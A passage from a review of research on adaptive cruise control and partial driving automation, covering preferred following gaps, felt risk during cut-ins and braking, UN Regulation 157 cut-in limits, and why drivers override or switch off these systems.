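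### Why the results conflict

None of these studies asked the same people what gap they wanted at Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3. Any claim that people want more room as automation increases therefore depends on comparing experiments that used different roads and questions. The loss-of-control explanation is plausible, but the prediction that would best test it, that the same person wants a larger gap at higher levels of automation, remains untested.

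The samples are also narrow. Most of the simulator studies used students or other young people. The Stuttgart drivers were older, but they worked for a car maker, liked technology, and mostly drove defensively already. Only three of the 42 counted as aggressive or very aggressive. One might expect close followers to be the main group that wants a milder car, but that study had very few of them.

Exposure was short in all the studies, from ten seconds per gap to one or two drives. Someone who has never used ACC doesn't know when it will brake, and a longer gap makes up for that. After a few weeks they will know, and may want the extra room less. In Stuttgart, trust rose measurably after a single trip. Preferences from a first encounter are probably a good guide to a new car's initial setting, but they probably don't predict well what its owner will choose a year later.

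Simulators tend to make gaps feel more critical, but this should affect manual and automated driving alike, so a difference between the two should be more reliable than the exact figures. The order of the drives also strengthens the main finding. Saljoqi and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both measured manual driving first. If people follow more closely as they get used to a simulator, as the drivers in the Louw experiment may have done, the later automated gaps should have been shorter, but they were longer.

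People who are new to an automated system therefore probably want somewhat more room than they leave when they drive themselves, though nobody yet knows how many tenths of a second more. A larger gap would also be safer for drivers who follow at under a second without knowing it. Copying their gap would reproduce an unsafe habit that they may not want from a car anyway.

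## Felt risk when other cars cut in, brake or change lanes

A driver who is comfortable with an automated car's steady following gap can still be frightened when another car moves into that gap or the car ahead brakes. For a few seconds, the gap is shorter than the driver would have chosen. How safe this feels depends on how short the gap gets, how fast it is closing and how the automated car responds.

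### Merging cars in a Level 2 simulator

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, asked 25 people to supervise partial automation (Level 2) in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove on a motorway at 100 km/h with a target time gap of 1.2 seconds. About once a minute, another car joined from a slip road and moved into the gap. At the same moment, the original lead car braked to 60 km/h, and the merging car had to brake too.

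The merging car left 5, 15 or 25 metres of room and braked at 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared. In a tenth event, the car ahead braked hard and nobody merged. Everyone experienced each event twice, in random order. After each one they rated from 0 to 10 how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation. This equation fitted the danger ratings best:

felt risk = 9.38 − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap) + 0.20 × braking − 0.038 × years licensed + 0.47 if female

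Here ln is the natural logarithm, the gap is in metres, and braking is the deceleration of the car ahead in metres per second squared (m/s²). For a man who has held a licence for 19 years, about the average in the experiment, the equation gives a felt risk of 2.3 when a car merges and brakes at 8 m/s² and the smallest gap is 25 metres. If the smallest gap is 5 metres, the felt risk is 6.3. Halving the smallest gap always adds 1.7 points, while braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² adds 1.2.

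The equation accounts for 94% of the variation between events in the average rating, but only 49% of the variation in individual ratings. Designers can therefore use it to identify which cut-ins most people dislike, but it poorly predicts what a particular driver will feel. The fit also excludes three people whose car nearly touched the one ahead in the worst event, and who presumably had the most reason to be frightened.

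Hard braking felt about as risky with a merge as without one. But the researchers could compare the two only at 25 metres, the mildest merge, so a close cut-in may still feel riskier than an equally short gap that arises another way.

Trust varied less than felt risk. Twelve people never rated their trust below 7 except after the most critical event. Trust was also 0.37 points higher the second time people met an event. On a separate questionnaire, it rose from 6.8 before the drive to 7.9 afterwards, despite 20 alarming events, apparently because the system had handled them. Only two people trusted the system less after the drive, and one of them thought there had been a crash.

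### Felt risk as the difficulty of avoiding a crash

That equation describes ratings without explaining them. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, started instead from the link Ray Fuller drew between felt risk and the difficulty of driving. They define difficulty as the smallest change in the car's velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take it off a collision course:

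felt risk = smallest change in velocity × (own speed ÷ reference speed)^α

The second factor makes the same situation feel riskier at higher speed, because a crash would be more severe. The exponent α sets how much riskier, but the merging data were not enough to estimate it because the car's speed varied so little.

In one example, a car travelling at 16.7 metres per second is 50 metres behind another travelling at 8.3. To avoid a collision by braking alone, the following car must slow by 8.3 metres per second. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, it could instead move 1.8 metres sideways in the six seconds before it reaches the car ahead, which requires a sideways speed of only 0.3 metres per second. The model uses the smaller of these two changes in speed.

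In a straight approach like this one, the difficulty is roughly the car's width divided by the time to collision, so it grows in the same way as the second term of Kondoh's risk-feeling formula. It would be zero in steady following, but people still feel some unease then. The model therefore adds an imagined closing speed to represent the chance that the other driver does something unexpected or that one's own car holds its speed imprecisely. Without this addition, the model's fit to the merging data falls from 0.90 to 0.58, where 1 would be perfect.

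He and colleagues compared four models on two sets of simulator data. One set came from the Level 2 merging experiment, and the other from manual driving at 90 km/h, in which stationary obstacles suddenly appeared at various places ahead. The figures show how well each model fitted the average ratings.

| Model | Merging cars | Sudden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of avoiding a collision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
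| Gap and braking of the car ahead | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Probability and energy of a crash | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Map of danger around the car | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The gap-and-braking model did badly with obstacles, registering only 9% of them, because most were not straight ahead. The avoidance model's advantage is with hazards to the side. For a car in the same lane, it was no more accurate than a simple sum of gap and braking. It also accounts for only one other vehicle at a time, so swerving into the next lane counts as an easy escape even if a lorry is already there.

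### How long the feeling lasts

A single rating cannot distinguish a brief fright from prolonged unease. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short videos of automated motorway driving and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. The researchers used 141,628 ratings to estimate how felt risk rose and fell during 105 events.

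Felt risk peaked at similar levels in two of the study's clips: 5.4 when the car followed another closely and 5.1 when the car ahead braked. But the average over the whole clip was 5.4 for close following and 2.8 for braking. A steady gap that is too short can feel as risky as an emergency and keep feeling that way.

The researchers also trained a neural network to predict felt risk from the cars' movements. Closing speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash accounted for 43% of the network's prediction when risk was medium and steady, and 58% when it was at the same level but rising. Distance and the cars' speeds mattered more once risk was falling. If people judge risk the way the network does, then to reassure them after a cut-in, their car must both stop closing in on the other car and widen the gap again.

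The estimated timing is less certain than the ratings. The team took the shape of each rise and fall in felt risk from continuous ratings by 25 people in a simulator, apparently those in the 2022 experiment. The 2023 paper did not use that experiment's continuous ratings to study timing, because people pressed the sensor in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk. People watching a video also feel no braking and are in no danger.

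Some evidence suggests that the feeling of risk can reverse quickly. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* reports that 32 people in a simulated automated car felt more at risk while it braked or cornered, then felt relief or even positive comfort as the ride went on.

### The cut-in that a system must survive

For conditional automation (Level 3), the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, defines which cut-ins a system must handle without a crash. The 2023 text requires it to avoid a collision if

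time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

with times in seconds and speeds in metres per second. The first term is the distance needed to brake away the closing speed at 6 metres per second squared, divided by that speed. The remaining 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the car brakes.

The rule uses the time to collision at the moment the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. It also requires that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, and that the car keeps a steady speed. The merging cars in the Delft simulator braked as they came in, so the rule would not have covered them.

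At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which is a distance of 11.8 metres. The gap shrinks by 3.5 metres before the brakes act. The car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared for 1.7 seconds, closing the remaining 8.3 metres, so the bumpers are almost touching when the two speeds match.

| Closing speed | Shortest time to collision | Distance | Time gap at 100 km/h |
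|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m | 0.14 s |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m | 0.43 s |
| 15 m/s | 1.60 s | 24.0 m | 0.86 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m | 1.45 s |

A system that does this has passed, but few people would want to be in the car. The cut-in at 10 metres per second scores 6.6 on Kondoh's formula if the car is travelling at 100 km/h, compared with 1 for steady following at one second. The formula is only rough at such short gaps. Braking this hard counts as an emergency manoeuvre, and the occupant may look up to see another car filling the windscreen. The system may have calculated that it can stop in time, but the occupant can't know this until it has.

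The formula identifies only the crashes that a system has to avoid, and a good system would seldom go near that limit. Under another clause of the regulation, the system should anticipate events, such as a vehicle cutting in, so that the car moves gently and reduces risk before a situation becomes critical, but the clause contains no number. A system that slows only after the other car has crossed the line and one that eases off as soon as that car starts to drift could both pass the cut-in test, but they would feel very different to passengers.

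### Braking early and gently

McLaughlin (1998), in *Measurement of Driver Preferences and Intervention Responses*, tested how drivers want the car to brake. Twenty Ford employees drove a prototype with ACC (Level 1) on a Michigan motorway. With ACC set to 70 mph, they repeatedly came up behind a car travelling at 55 mph, and the system slowed them in one of five ways. They then rated the braking on several scales from −3 to 3. The table gives the median ratings, with braking in fractions of g, the acceleration of gravity.

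| Peak braking | Distance to car ahead at the peak | Late (−) or early (+) | Unsafe (−) or safe (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 g | 91 m | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 g | 58 m | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 g | 76 m | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.21 g | 61 m | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 0.29 g | 53 m | −1.8 | −1.5 |

Ten people liked the 0.06 g braking best, seven preferred the 0.10 g braking, and the other three had tied favourites. The difference between ten and seven could easily be due to chance. McLaughlin's summary recommends braking at about 0.06 g at 61 to 76 metres. This is a sensible compromise between the two favourites, but none of the five profiles combined those values.

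How safe drivers felt seems to have depended more on how hard the car braked than on where it braked. The 0.10 g and 0.21 g profiles peaked at almost the same distance, yet drivers found the gentler one safe and the harder one slightly unsafe. They also thought the harder braking came later, although it peaked 3 metres sooner. Perhaps people take hard braking as a sign that the system detected the other car late.

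Even the hardest braking left plenty of room. Slowing by 15 mph at a steady 0.29 g uses up 8 metres of the gap, and the cars were still 53 metres apart when the braking peaked. Slowing by the same amount at 0.06 g uses up 38 metres and takes about 11 seconds. The gentle profile felt much safer, although the others would not have caused a crash either.

When the drivers slowed the car themselves behind the same lead car, their median peak deceleration was also 0.06 g. But those who braked harder did not prefer harder braking from ACC. With 18 people and a narrow range of braking, the study could have missed a moderate link between the two.

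In another approach, ACC braked too weakly and the drivers had to intervene. Of the 19 drivers with usable recordings, 13 moved their foot towards the brake before ACC had begun to slow the car. Fifteen held a foot over the brake pedal for a while. Seventeen braked, on average 4.4 seconds before they would have hit the car ahead, when the time gap had fallen to 0.9 seconds.

A driver who holds a foot over the brake doubts the system, but a log of overrides and disengagements would not show this unless the driver pressed the pedal. Earlier braking might prevent some of that doubt by showing the driver that the car has reacted. The braking can be gentle, because people can feel a deceleration of about 0.01 g, according to research by Forbes that McLaughlin cites.

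Gentle braking is often impossible after a cut-in. A car closing at 10 metres per second needs 85 metres to match the other car's speed when braking at 0.06 g, about twice the length of a 1.5-second gap at 100 km/h. How hard the car must brake depends mostly on how much room the other driver left and how early the system detected the cut-in.

The ratings come from employees of one car maker in one prototype, and today's drivers may be used to different braking. Participants knew they would meet a slower car each time, but they had no warning of the weak braking, so their reaction to it is probably closer to how people would react on an ordinary journey.

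### Changing lanes

Lane changes on real roads also suggest that the length of a gap matters less when it is growing. In *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022) analysed 1,546 lane changes that a drone had filmed on German motorways. In each case a faster car had just passed a slower one, and then either the faster car moved back in front or the slower car moved out behind it. The drivers were in manual control. Nobody asked them how safe they felt, so the researchers assumed that people change lanes only when they think it is safe, and took the gap as evidence of that judgement.

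| | Faster car moves in ahead | Slower car moves out behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 714 | 832 |
| Average distance | 17.3 m | 10.7 m |
| Average time headway | 0.62 s | 0.38 s |
| Distance left if both cars brake to a stop | 50 m | 31 m |

Drivers left more room when the other car was behind them. del Re and Olaverri-Monreal conclude that the same gap seems less safe from the front car than from the rear one. Another possible explanation is that drivers who have finished overtaking are in less of a hurry to change lanes.

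Both headways are far below the one second that researchers often use as a warning level, but the braking calculation still leaves a comfortable margin because the front car was 5 or 6 metres per second faster and the gap was opening. People who accept 0.38 seconds here would probably not accept it when following a car at a constant distance. An ACC is therefore likely to seem overcautious if it brakes to restore its time gap when the car in front is already pulling away.

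The results were less consistent when a car moved into a space between two others. In 316 such cases, drivers left about four times as much distance behind them as ahead, but the braking calculation suggested that they were safer with respect to the car ahead. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) also found that drivers kept a larger safety margin to the car ahead. Which side drivers seem to protect depends on how one measures safety, so these data are a weak basis for deciding how an automated car should divide the space.

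When a car changes lanes by itself, it may suddenly leave the driver behind with a short gap that they did not choose. The person supervising the system is looking ahead and may still feel perfectly safe. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) describes tests of driver assistance systems in live traffic, where some lane changes began closer to the vehicle in the next lane than UN Regulation No. 171 allows. Even the most restrained of the three cars often forced the driver behind to react.

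## Why drivers override or switch off a system whose gap does not suit them

A driver who dislikes the gap that adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps can pick another setting, press the accelerator, press the brake or switch the system off. Drivers who find the gap too long usually want to go faster, and they can press the accelerator without switching ACC off. Those who find the gap too short, or the car slow to brake, press the brake, which switches ACC off. But drivers also use both pedals for other reasons, such as leaving the motorway, so frequent interventions don't prove that the gap was wrong.

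### A gap that feels too long

At 100 km/h, a time gap of 2.2 seconds is 61 metres. Suppose another car moves into this space and settles 28 metres, or 1.0 second, behind the old lead car. The ACC car is now only 29 metres behind the new car and has to drop back 32 metres to restore its gap. If it drives 5 km/h slower, this takes about 23 seconds, and by then a second car may have moved in.

The driver loses very little time. Each car that cuts in puts the ACC car 32 metres, or 1.2 seconds, further back, so twenty of them would delay it by only 23 seconds. The irritation probably comes more from feeling the car slow down each time, and from knowing that the driver behind sees no reason for it, than from the delay.

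We don't have a good count of how often long gaps lead to cut-ins, but cut-ins were common enough that Raju and colleagues avoided the longest setting in their road test. In the German drone footage, drivers who moved back in front of a slower car left an average of 17.3 metres behind them. A 61-metre gap has ample space for that, while a 28-metre gap has just enough. Comparing the settings fairly would be difficult because drivers may choose long gaps mainly on quiet roads, where few people need to change lanes.

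Pressing the accelerator is a poor way to correct a gap that is always too long. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second, with a setting of 2.2 seconds, accelerates to shorten the gap from 66 metres to 56 and then releases the pedal. The simple controller described earlier, with a response time of 2 seconds, would brake at 2.3 metres per second squared to restore the gap. A commercial ACC would probably brake more gently, but it would still drop back, and the driver might press the pedal again. A setting of 1.8 seconds, or 54 metres, would avoid this. A driver who finds even the shortest setting too long can only keep overriding the system or stop using it.

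### A gap that feels too short, or braking that feels late

Drivers in the experiment by Saljoqi and colleagues felt less safe when no setting suited them. Even so, a driver may put up with a gap that is slightly too short until the car ahead slows, and then brake before finding out whether ACC would have slowed the car enough.

The clearest road evidence comes from a study by Xiong and Boyle, summarised in *Resuming manual control or not* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017). It examined moments when ACC was already slowing the car, sorted by time to collision and how fast the distance was shrinking. Drivers braked in 56% of near-crashes, 42% of less serious conflicts and 7% of low-risk events. They were more likely to brake when they had chosen a short gap setting, perhaps because it left less time to wait and see. The ACC in the study did not work at low speeds and could brake only moderately,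 so drivers often had good reason to step in.

Drivers who brake must also switch ACC back on afterwards, which might make some of them put off braking. A survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation (Level 2) points to a similar effect with steering. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose systems stay on when they steer were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Its lead author, Alexandra Mueller, thinks that having to reactivate a system repeatedly may discourage people from intervening. The survey did not cover braking, so the comparison is only suggestive.

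### What the logs record

Drivers usually switch ACC off for reasons that have little to do with danger. In a Dutch field operational test by Viti and colleagues, drivers switched it off by braking lightly in 65 to 70% of cases, without braking in 20 to 25%, and by braking hard in only 5 to 10%.

Many of these cases have nothing to do with the gap either. In a controlled road experiment, Pereira and colleagues recorded why drivers switched off a full-range ACC, which works down to a standstill. Drivers were leaving the motorway in 51% of cases and changing lanes in 13%. In another 22%, a vehicle cut in or the lead vehicle changed lanes, and in 13% the car was catching up with a slower vehicle. So at most about a third of the cases could have been complaints about how ACC was following.

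Drivers of cars with more automation also intervene often. Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT recorded nearly ten transfers of control per drive with a hands-free system, according to American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021). The figure probably includes switching the system on as well as off. Gershon had expected people to switch it on when it became available and leave it on until the end of the motorway. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) attributes many of the transfers to the system not doing what drivers expected or preferred. They may have disliked the gap, but it could equally have been the speed or the lane.

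Varotto and colleagues studied following more closely. Twenty-three BMW employees drove a BMW with full-range ACC on a motorway near Munich during peak hours in 2015. They first tried the four gap settings, from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds, and picked the one they preferred. Then they drove 35.5 kilometres as they would in everyday life. The researchers left out every intervention within ten seconds of a lane change and analysed about six and a half hours in which ACC was following another vehicle.

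In that time drivers pressed the accelerator 106 times and switched ACC off 55 times, by braking or with the button. This is about one intervention every two and a half minutes. These were the average conditions just before each choice:

| | Left ACC on | Pressed accelerator | Switched ACC off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 73 km/h | 87 km/h | 95 km/h |
| Distance to vehicle ahead | 37 m | 39 m | 50 m |
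| Actual time gap minus chosen gap | 0.36 s | 0.16 s | 0.57 s |
| Closing speed | 0.8 km/h | 1.0 km/h | 7.8 km/h |
| Time since ACC was switched on | 152 s | 50 s | 76 s |

When drivers switched ACC off, the gap was longer than the one they had chosen in 86% of cases, and they were catching up with the vehicle ahead in 80%. They were therefore reacting mostly to a shrinking gap rather than a steady gap that was too short. Few of these moments can have been urgent, because at the average distance and closing speed in the table, the cars would have taken about 23 seconds to collide.

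The overrides fit the complaint about slowing. The car was decelerating in 76% of them, and nearly half came within seven seconds of switching ACC on. ACC may slow the car at that point to open a longer gap than the driver had been keeping. But a set speed that was too low would produce the same pattern, and in some cases the driver was already travelling faster than the set speed.

### Which conditions make drivers step in

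To separate these influences, Varotto's team fitted a mixed logit model. For each second of driving, the model scores three options: leave ACC on, press the accelerator, or switch it off. The higher an option's score, the more likely the driver is to choose it. The score also includes a term for each driver, because some people intervene more than others in the same conditions.

The table converts the main estimates to show how many times more likely a driver was to intervene in any given second. A dash means the final model has no such term for that choice, generally because the researchers found no significant effect.

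| Change in conditions | Pressing the accelerator | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap one second shorter | – | 1.5 times |
| Closing speed 10 km/h higher | 0.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Car slowing at 1 m/s² instead of holding its speed | 4.6 times | – |
| Another vehicle has just cut in | 2.8 times | – |
| A vehicle will cut in within three seconds | – | 5.9 times |
| Close to a slip road where traffic joins | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
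| Less than 1.6 km before an exit | – | 6.7 times |
| ACC on for 5 seconds instead of 60 | 6.3 times | 1.6 times |

Drivers tended to switch ACC off just before a vehicle cut in, and to press the accelerator just after. Varotto's team thinks drivers switch it off because they foresee the cut-in and doubt that ACC will handle it. The accelerator presses are consistent with drivers finding it excessive when ACC drops back to restore its gap, although the estimated effect on these presses narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

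The first of these two findings has another possible explanation. The researchers could not observe what drivers expected, so they counted the cut-ins that followed. A driver who brakes to let someone in from a slip road also switches ACC off just before a cut-in, but out of courtesy rather than fear. Braking may also cause the cut-in by opening a space that another driver takes.

The chosen gap setting made no significant difference to either kind of intervention, but these drivers had just picked the setting they liked best. Settings may still matter, because people who had to use one that someone else chose might intervene far more.

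### A range of acceptable risk

Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous-discrete choices of control transitions and speed regulations*, reanalysed the same drives using Ray Fuller's idea that drivers keep felt risk and difficulty within limits. In this version, each driver has a lowest and a highest acceptable level of risk, and makes up to three decisions:

1. The driver compares the felt risk with the acceptable range. If it lies inside, the driver does nothing.
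2. If the risk is too high, the driver either switches ACC off or lowers the set speed. If it is too low, the driver either presses the accelerator or raises the set speed.
3. A driver who changes the set speed also decides by how much.

The main part of the equation for felt risk is

felt risk = −0.061 × time gap + 0.030 × closing speed + 0.452 × cars about to cut in − 0.291 × relative acceleration

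The time gap is in seconds and counts only above 30 km/h. Closing speed is in km/h. Relative acceleration, in metres per second squared, is the acceleration of the vehicle ahead minus one's own. The felt-risk scale has no natural unit, but its terms can be compared. Shortening the gap by one second adds as much felt risk as raising the closing speed by 2 km/h, and a car about to cut in adds as much as raising it by 15 km/h.

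This gives the steady gap far less weight than Kondoh's risk formula does, where shortening the gap from 2 seconds to 1 second doubles felt risk. The difference may be because the Munich drivers chose their own setting. Those who followed at 1.0 second usually liked that gap, so a short gap was only a weak sign that a driver felt unsafe.

The range of risk that drivers accepted was wider when ACC had been on for longer, and narrower among drivers who described themselves as patient and careful. When the risk was too high, drivers near an exit or a slip road were much more likely to switch ACC off than to lower the set speed. When the risk was too low, drivers tended to use the accelerator soon after switching ACC on, and to raise the set speed later in the drive.

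*Modelling decisions of control transitions and target speed regulations*, the journal version of this work, concludes that Fuller's theory can account for these decisions. It can, but the data could hardly have contradicted this, because the researchers inferred how much risk drivers felt from what they did instead of asking them. A driver who pressed the accelerator counts as having felt too little risk, though the real reason may have been impatience. The model also leaves out the option of changing the gap setting, the most obvious response to an unsuitable gap. Because the study had only 23 drivers, all from one car maker, the model is better as a description of those drives than as a forecast for other people.

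### What drivers say

Researchers ask drivers about their reasons directly in surveys, but often leave the gap off the list of answers. *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, a paper by Klingegård and Larsson for the ESV vehicle safety conference, reports a survey of 1,002 users of ACC and 461 users of lane keeping assistance, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Most of the second group also used ACC. Respondents ticked the situations in which they had needed to turn a system off even though they wanted to use it.

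| Situation | ACC | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty sensors | 45% | 13% |
| Complex traffic | 43% | 27% |
| Bad weather | 31% | 48% |
| Darkness | 7% | 21% |
| Glare | 6% | 45% |
| None | 20% | 18% |

Lane keeping depends on detecting road markings, which would explain its trouble with glare and weather. "Complex traffic" is the only answer that might include cut-ins or an unsuitable gap, and it was far more common for ACC than for lane keeping. Only 41% of ACC users felt comfortable using it in heavy traffic, compared with 97% on motorways. The paper gives the same ACC counts for a different question, about how the system improves driving, so one set must be an error. The second set is probably the wrong one, because it would mean that only 7% of ACC users found driving mentally easier with the system.

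Outright dislike was less common. About 6% of ACC users and about 9% of lane keeping users often or always turned the system off because it made driving worse, and 88% of ACC users trusted it to keep its speed and distance. These figures overstate acceptance of both systems because Klingegård and Larsson left out the 10% of ACC owners and 28% of lane keeping owners who never used them. They also recruited participants through a Facebook advertisement, and 85% of the ACC users were men.

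Kidd and Reagan asked 51 employees of IIHS and its affiliate HLDI about ACC after they had driven one of several cars for up to three weeks. Drivers who agreed more strongly that the system made smooth, gentle changes also agreed more strongly that it improved the experience. This fits McLaughlin's finding that drivers felt safer with gentle braking, though people who like a system may rate it highly on every question. Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Skeptical of Adaptive Cruise Control, Lane Keeping Systems* (2018) adds that drivers in the study preferred an ACC that detected moving vehicles consistently. Kidd told eDriving that drivers want such features to "fit into their driving style". However, the participants were supposed to keep the systems on, so the study measured what they liked rather than when they would have switched the systems off.

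The gap is only one of many things drivers complain about in partial automation. *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), as quoted by Klingegård and Larsson, found that most uncomfortable moments came from lane centering that handled hills and junctions poorly.

Interviews give a better idea of what drivers do when the system does not suit them. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) searched interviews with 99 Tesla users for passages about braking and safety. In all 21 passages where people described the braking as unsafe, the car had not braked as they wanted. In seven others, people felt safe even though the car had not braked as they wanted, sometimes because they could take over quickly. One driver nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden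 braking. Another, who had never felt unsafe with the system, disengaged it by braking whenever the car was too slow to react to a stop sign. These drivers used a system for city streets as well as motorways, so much of the braking was not for a vehicle ahead.

Some people feel safe in the car partly because they can override it. A researcher relying on a log alone would count both of these drivers as dissatisfied, although both were content to keep using the system.

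### Warnings that come too early

Collision warnings create the same conflict in a simpler form. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 metres per second, and the warning sounds when they are 27 metres apart, at a time to collision of 2.7 seconds. A driver who responds in 1.0 second has 17 metres left and can avoid a crash by braking at 2.9 metres per second squared. A driver who was looking away and takes 1.5 seconds must brake at 4.2 metres per second squared. If the warning sounded at a time to collision of 4 seconds, that driver would need to brake at only 2.0 metres per second squared.

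An earlier warning is better for a distracted driver, but an attentive driver has probably already seen the other car and is about to brake, so the warning is a nuisance. The nuisance is the more common experience because most drivers are watching the road most of the time.

Voinea, Postelnicu and colleagues (2020) write in *Driving Performance and Technology Acceptance Evaluation in Real Traffic* that annoyed drivers may brake more slowly in response to warnings, ignore them or turn them off. In one study they cite, about 41% of participants would have used an off switch for collision warnings because of excessive or repeated false alerts. They also cite an estimate that such warnings could prevent 27% of rear-end crashes, so a driver who turns them off may lose substantial protection.

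Warnings about following distance are even more likely to annoy drivers. One system in the review showed its first visual warning at 1.7 seconds. The paper calls this a time to collision, but for a following-distance warning it is presumably a time gap. The average gap in everyday motorway driving is about 1.4 seconds, so the average driver would see the warning for much of the journey.

Voinea and colleagues built a smartphone app designed to avoid this by monitoring the driver as well as the road. For less urgent hazards it shows a symbol, and adds a sound only if the driver is looking away. An imminent collision always triggers the sound. Most of the 24 people who tried it on a 10-kilometre route left more room and drove more slowly with the app on. But they knew they were taking part in a test, and one short drive cannot show whether people would still tolerate the warnings after a month.

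### What each response costs

A driver who chooses a shorter setting keeps the assistance but loses some safety margin. At 30 metres per second, reducing the gap from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds shortens it by 24 metres. If ACC responds after 1.0 second and brakes at up to 3 metres per second squared, the longer setting lets it avoid a collision without the driver's help when the lead car brakes to a stop at up to 3.9 metres per second squared. At the shorter setting, that limit falls to 3.3. If the lead car brakes harder than ACC can handle, the driver has 0.8 seconds less to react at the shorter setting.

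A driver who overrides ACC by pressing the accelerator is at least paying attention, but goes without the system's braking and has a foot on the accelerator rather than the brake. Using the Munich data, Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, found that speed rose significantly after such overrides and fell after drivers switched ACC off. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) examined the same risk with a formal model of a car and driver. Once the model allowed the driver to override ACC at any time, a safe distance could no longer be guaranteed, because the driver could accelerate into the gap. This shows that the danger is possible, but not how common it is.

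Automatic emergency braking (AEB) may or may not remain available during an override. The Lincoln guide's warning concerns ACC's own braking, and the studies of the Munich drives do not report what the BMW's emergency braking would have done. A car might be designed to hold back emergency braking too when the driver presses the accelerator firmly, on the assumption that the driver means to carry on. Drivers should therefore check their car's manual and not count on AEB while pressing the accelerator.

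Braking makes the next few seconds safer because the car slows and the gap usually grows, but the risk comes later if the driver leaves ACC off. *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors*, a review by Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025), reports that most studies find people keep longer and steadier gaps with ACC than without it. It also cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which ACC helped drivers keep a larger safety margin when the vehicle ahead braked mildly or moderately. Drivers who switch ACC off because it follows too closely may leave a longer gap when driving manually, but those who switch it off because its gap is too long will almost certainly leave a shorter one.

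Even so, the overall effect of switching off ACC on safety is uncertain. People tend to use ACC in light traffic, as Varotto and colleagues point out, and this alone could make gaps with ACC look longer. IIHS has also found that drivers speed more with ACC on. Crash records don't clearly show that ACC prevents crashes, so we can't conclude from them that switching it off leads to more.

### Feeling safe with a system that needs watching

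Drivers who trust ACC too much are harder to find in the logs because they don't intervene. For *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) interviewed 103 users of partial automation. They propose that feeling too safe leads to misuse, just as feeling unsafe leads to disuse. In their model, the feeling of safety follows from trust, whereas Nordhoff and colleagues assumed the reverse in their earlier survey.

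Some drivers trust ACC too much because they don't know what it can't do. In a 2007 study by Llaneras, cited by Aldugom and colleagues, 99% of ACC users didn't know that their system failed to recognise stationary vehicles. Newer systems are more capable, but IIHS warns that ACC still may not react to vehicles that have already stopped. In a study by Dickie and Boyle, drivers who were unaware or unsure of ACC's limits were more likely to use it when tired or on winding roads. Drivers who knew the limits also trusted the system highly, so high trust alone was not the problem.

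Better information would help some of these drivers, but probably not all. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that people who correctly understood their car's capabilities did not always use it properly. Trust also tends to grow with experience, even when the system sometimes fails, according to studies that Aldugom and colleagues review. A driver who at first kept a foot near the brake out of unease may therefore stop doing so, even though the car is no more capable than before.

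Whether drivers stop paying attention seems to depend on the level of automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes a study in which drivers of a Volvo S90 became less attentive as they got used to its partial automation. With ACC alone, they were less likely to be disengaged than when they drove manually. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* was more reassuring about partial automation. Its 120 drivers borrowed cars for four weeks each and covered about 70,000 miles with both distance keeping and steering active. They did other things at the wheel, but this was not related to whether the systems were on.

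## What trials and surveys show about gap settings and acceptance

There is strong evidence that drivers choose different gaps when ACC lets them, and fair evidence that a gap they dislike makes them less comfortable. People may therefore use ACC more if they can adjust the gap, but the two large fleet tests described below can't show this because every driver had adjustable settings.

### Who chose which gap in Michigan

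NHTSA's *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998) describes how researchers at the University of Michigan lent ten Chrysler Concordes with ACC (Level 1) to 108 volunteers between July 1996 and September 1997. Eighty-four people had a car for two weeks and 24 had one for five. In the first week they could drive manually or use conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of other vehicles. ACC became available in the second week, so most people had it for only a week. Together they drove 35,033 miles with ACC on, without a crash.

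This ACC slowed the car by closing the throttle and downshifting, which gave at most about 0.07 g of deceleration. It could not use the brakes, so the driver had to brake when the car needed to slow harder. Three buttons set the time gap to about 1.1, 1.5 or 2.1 seconds.

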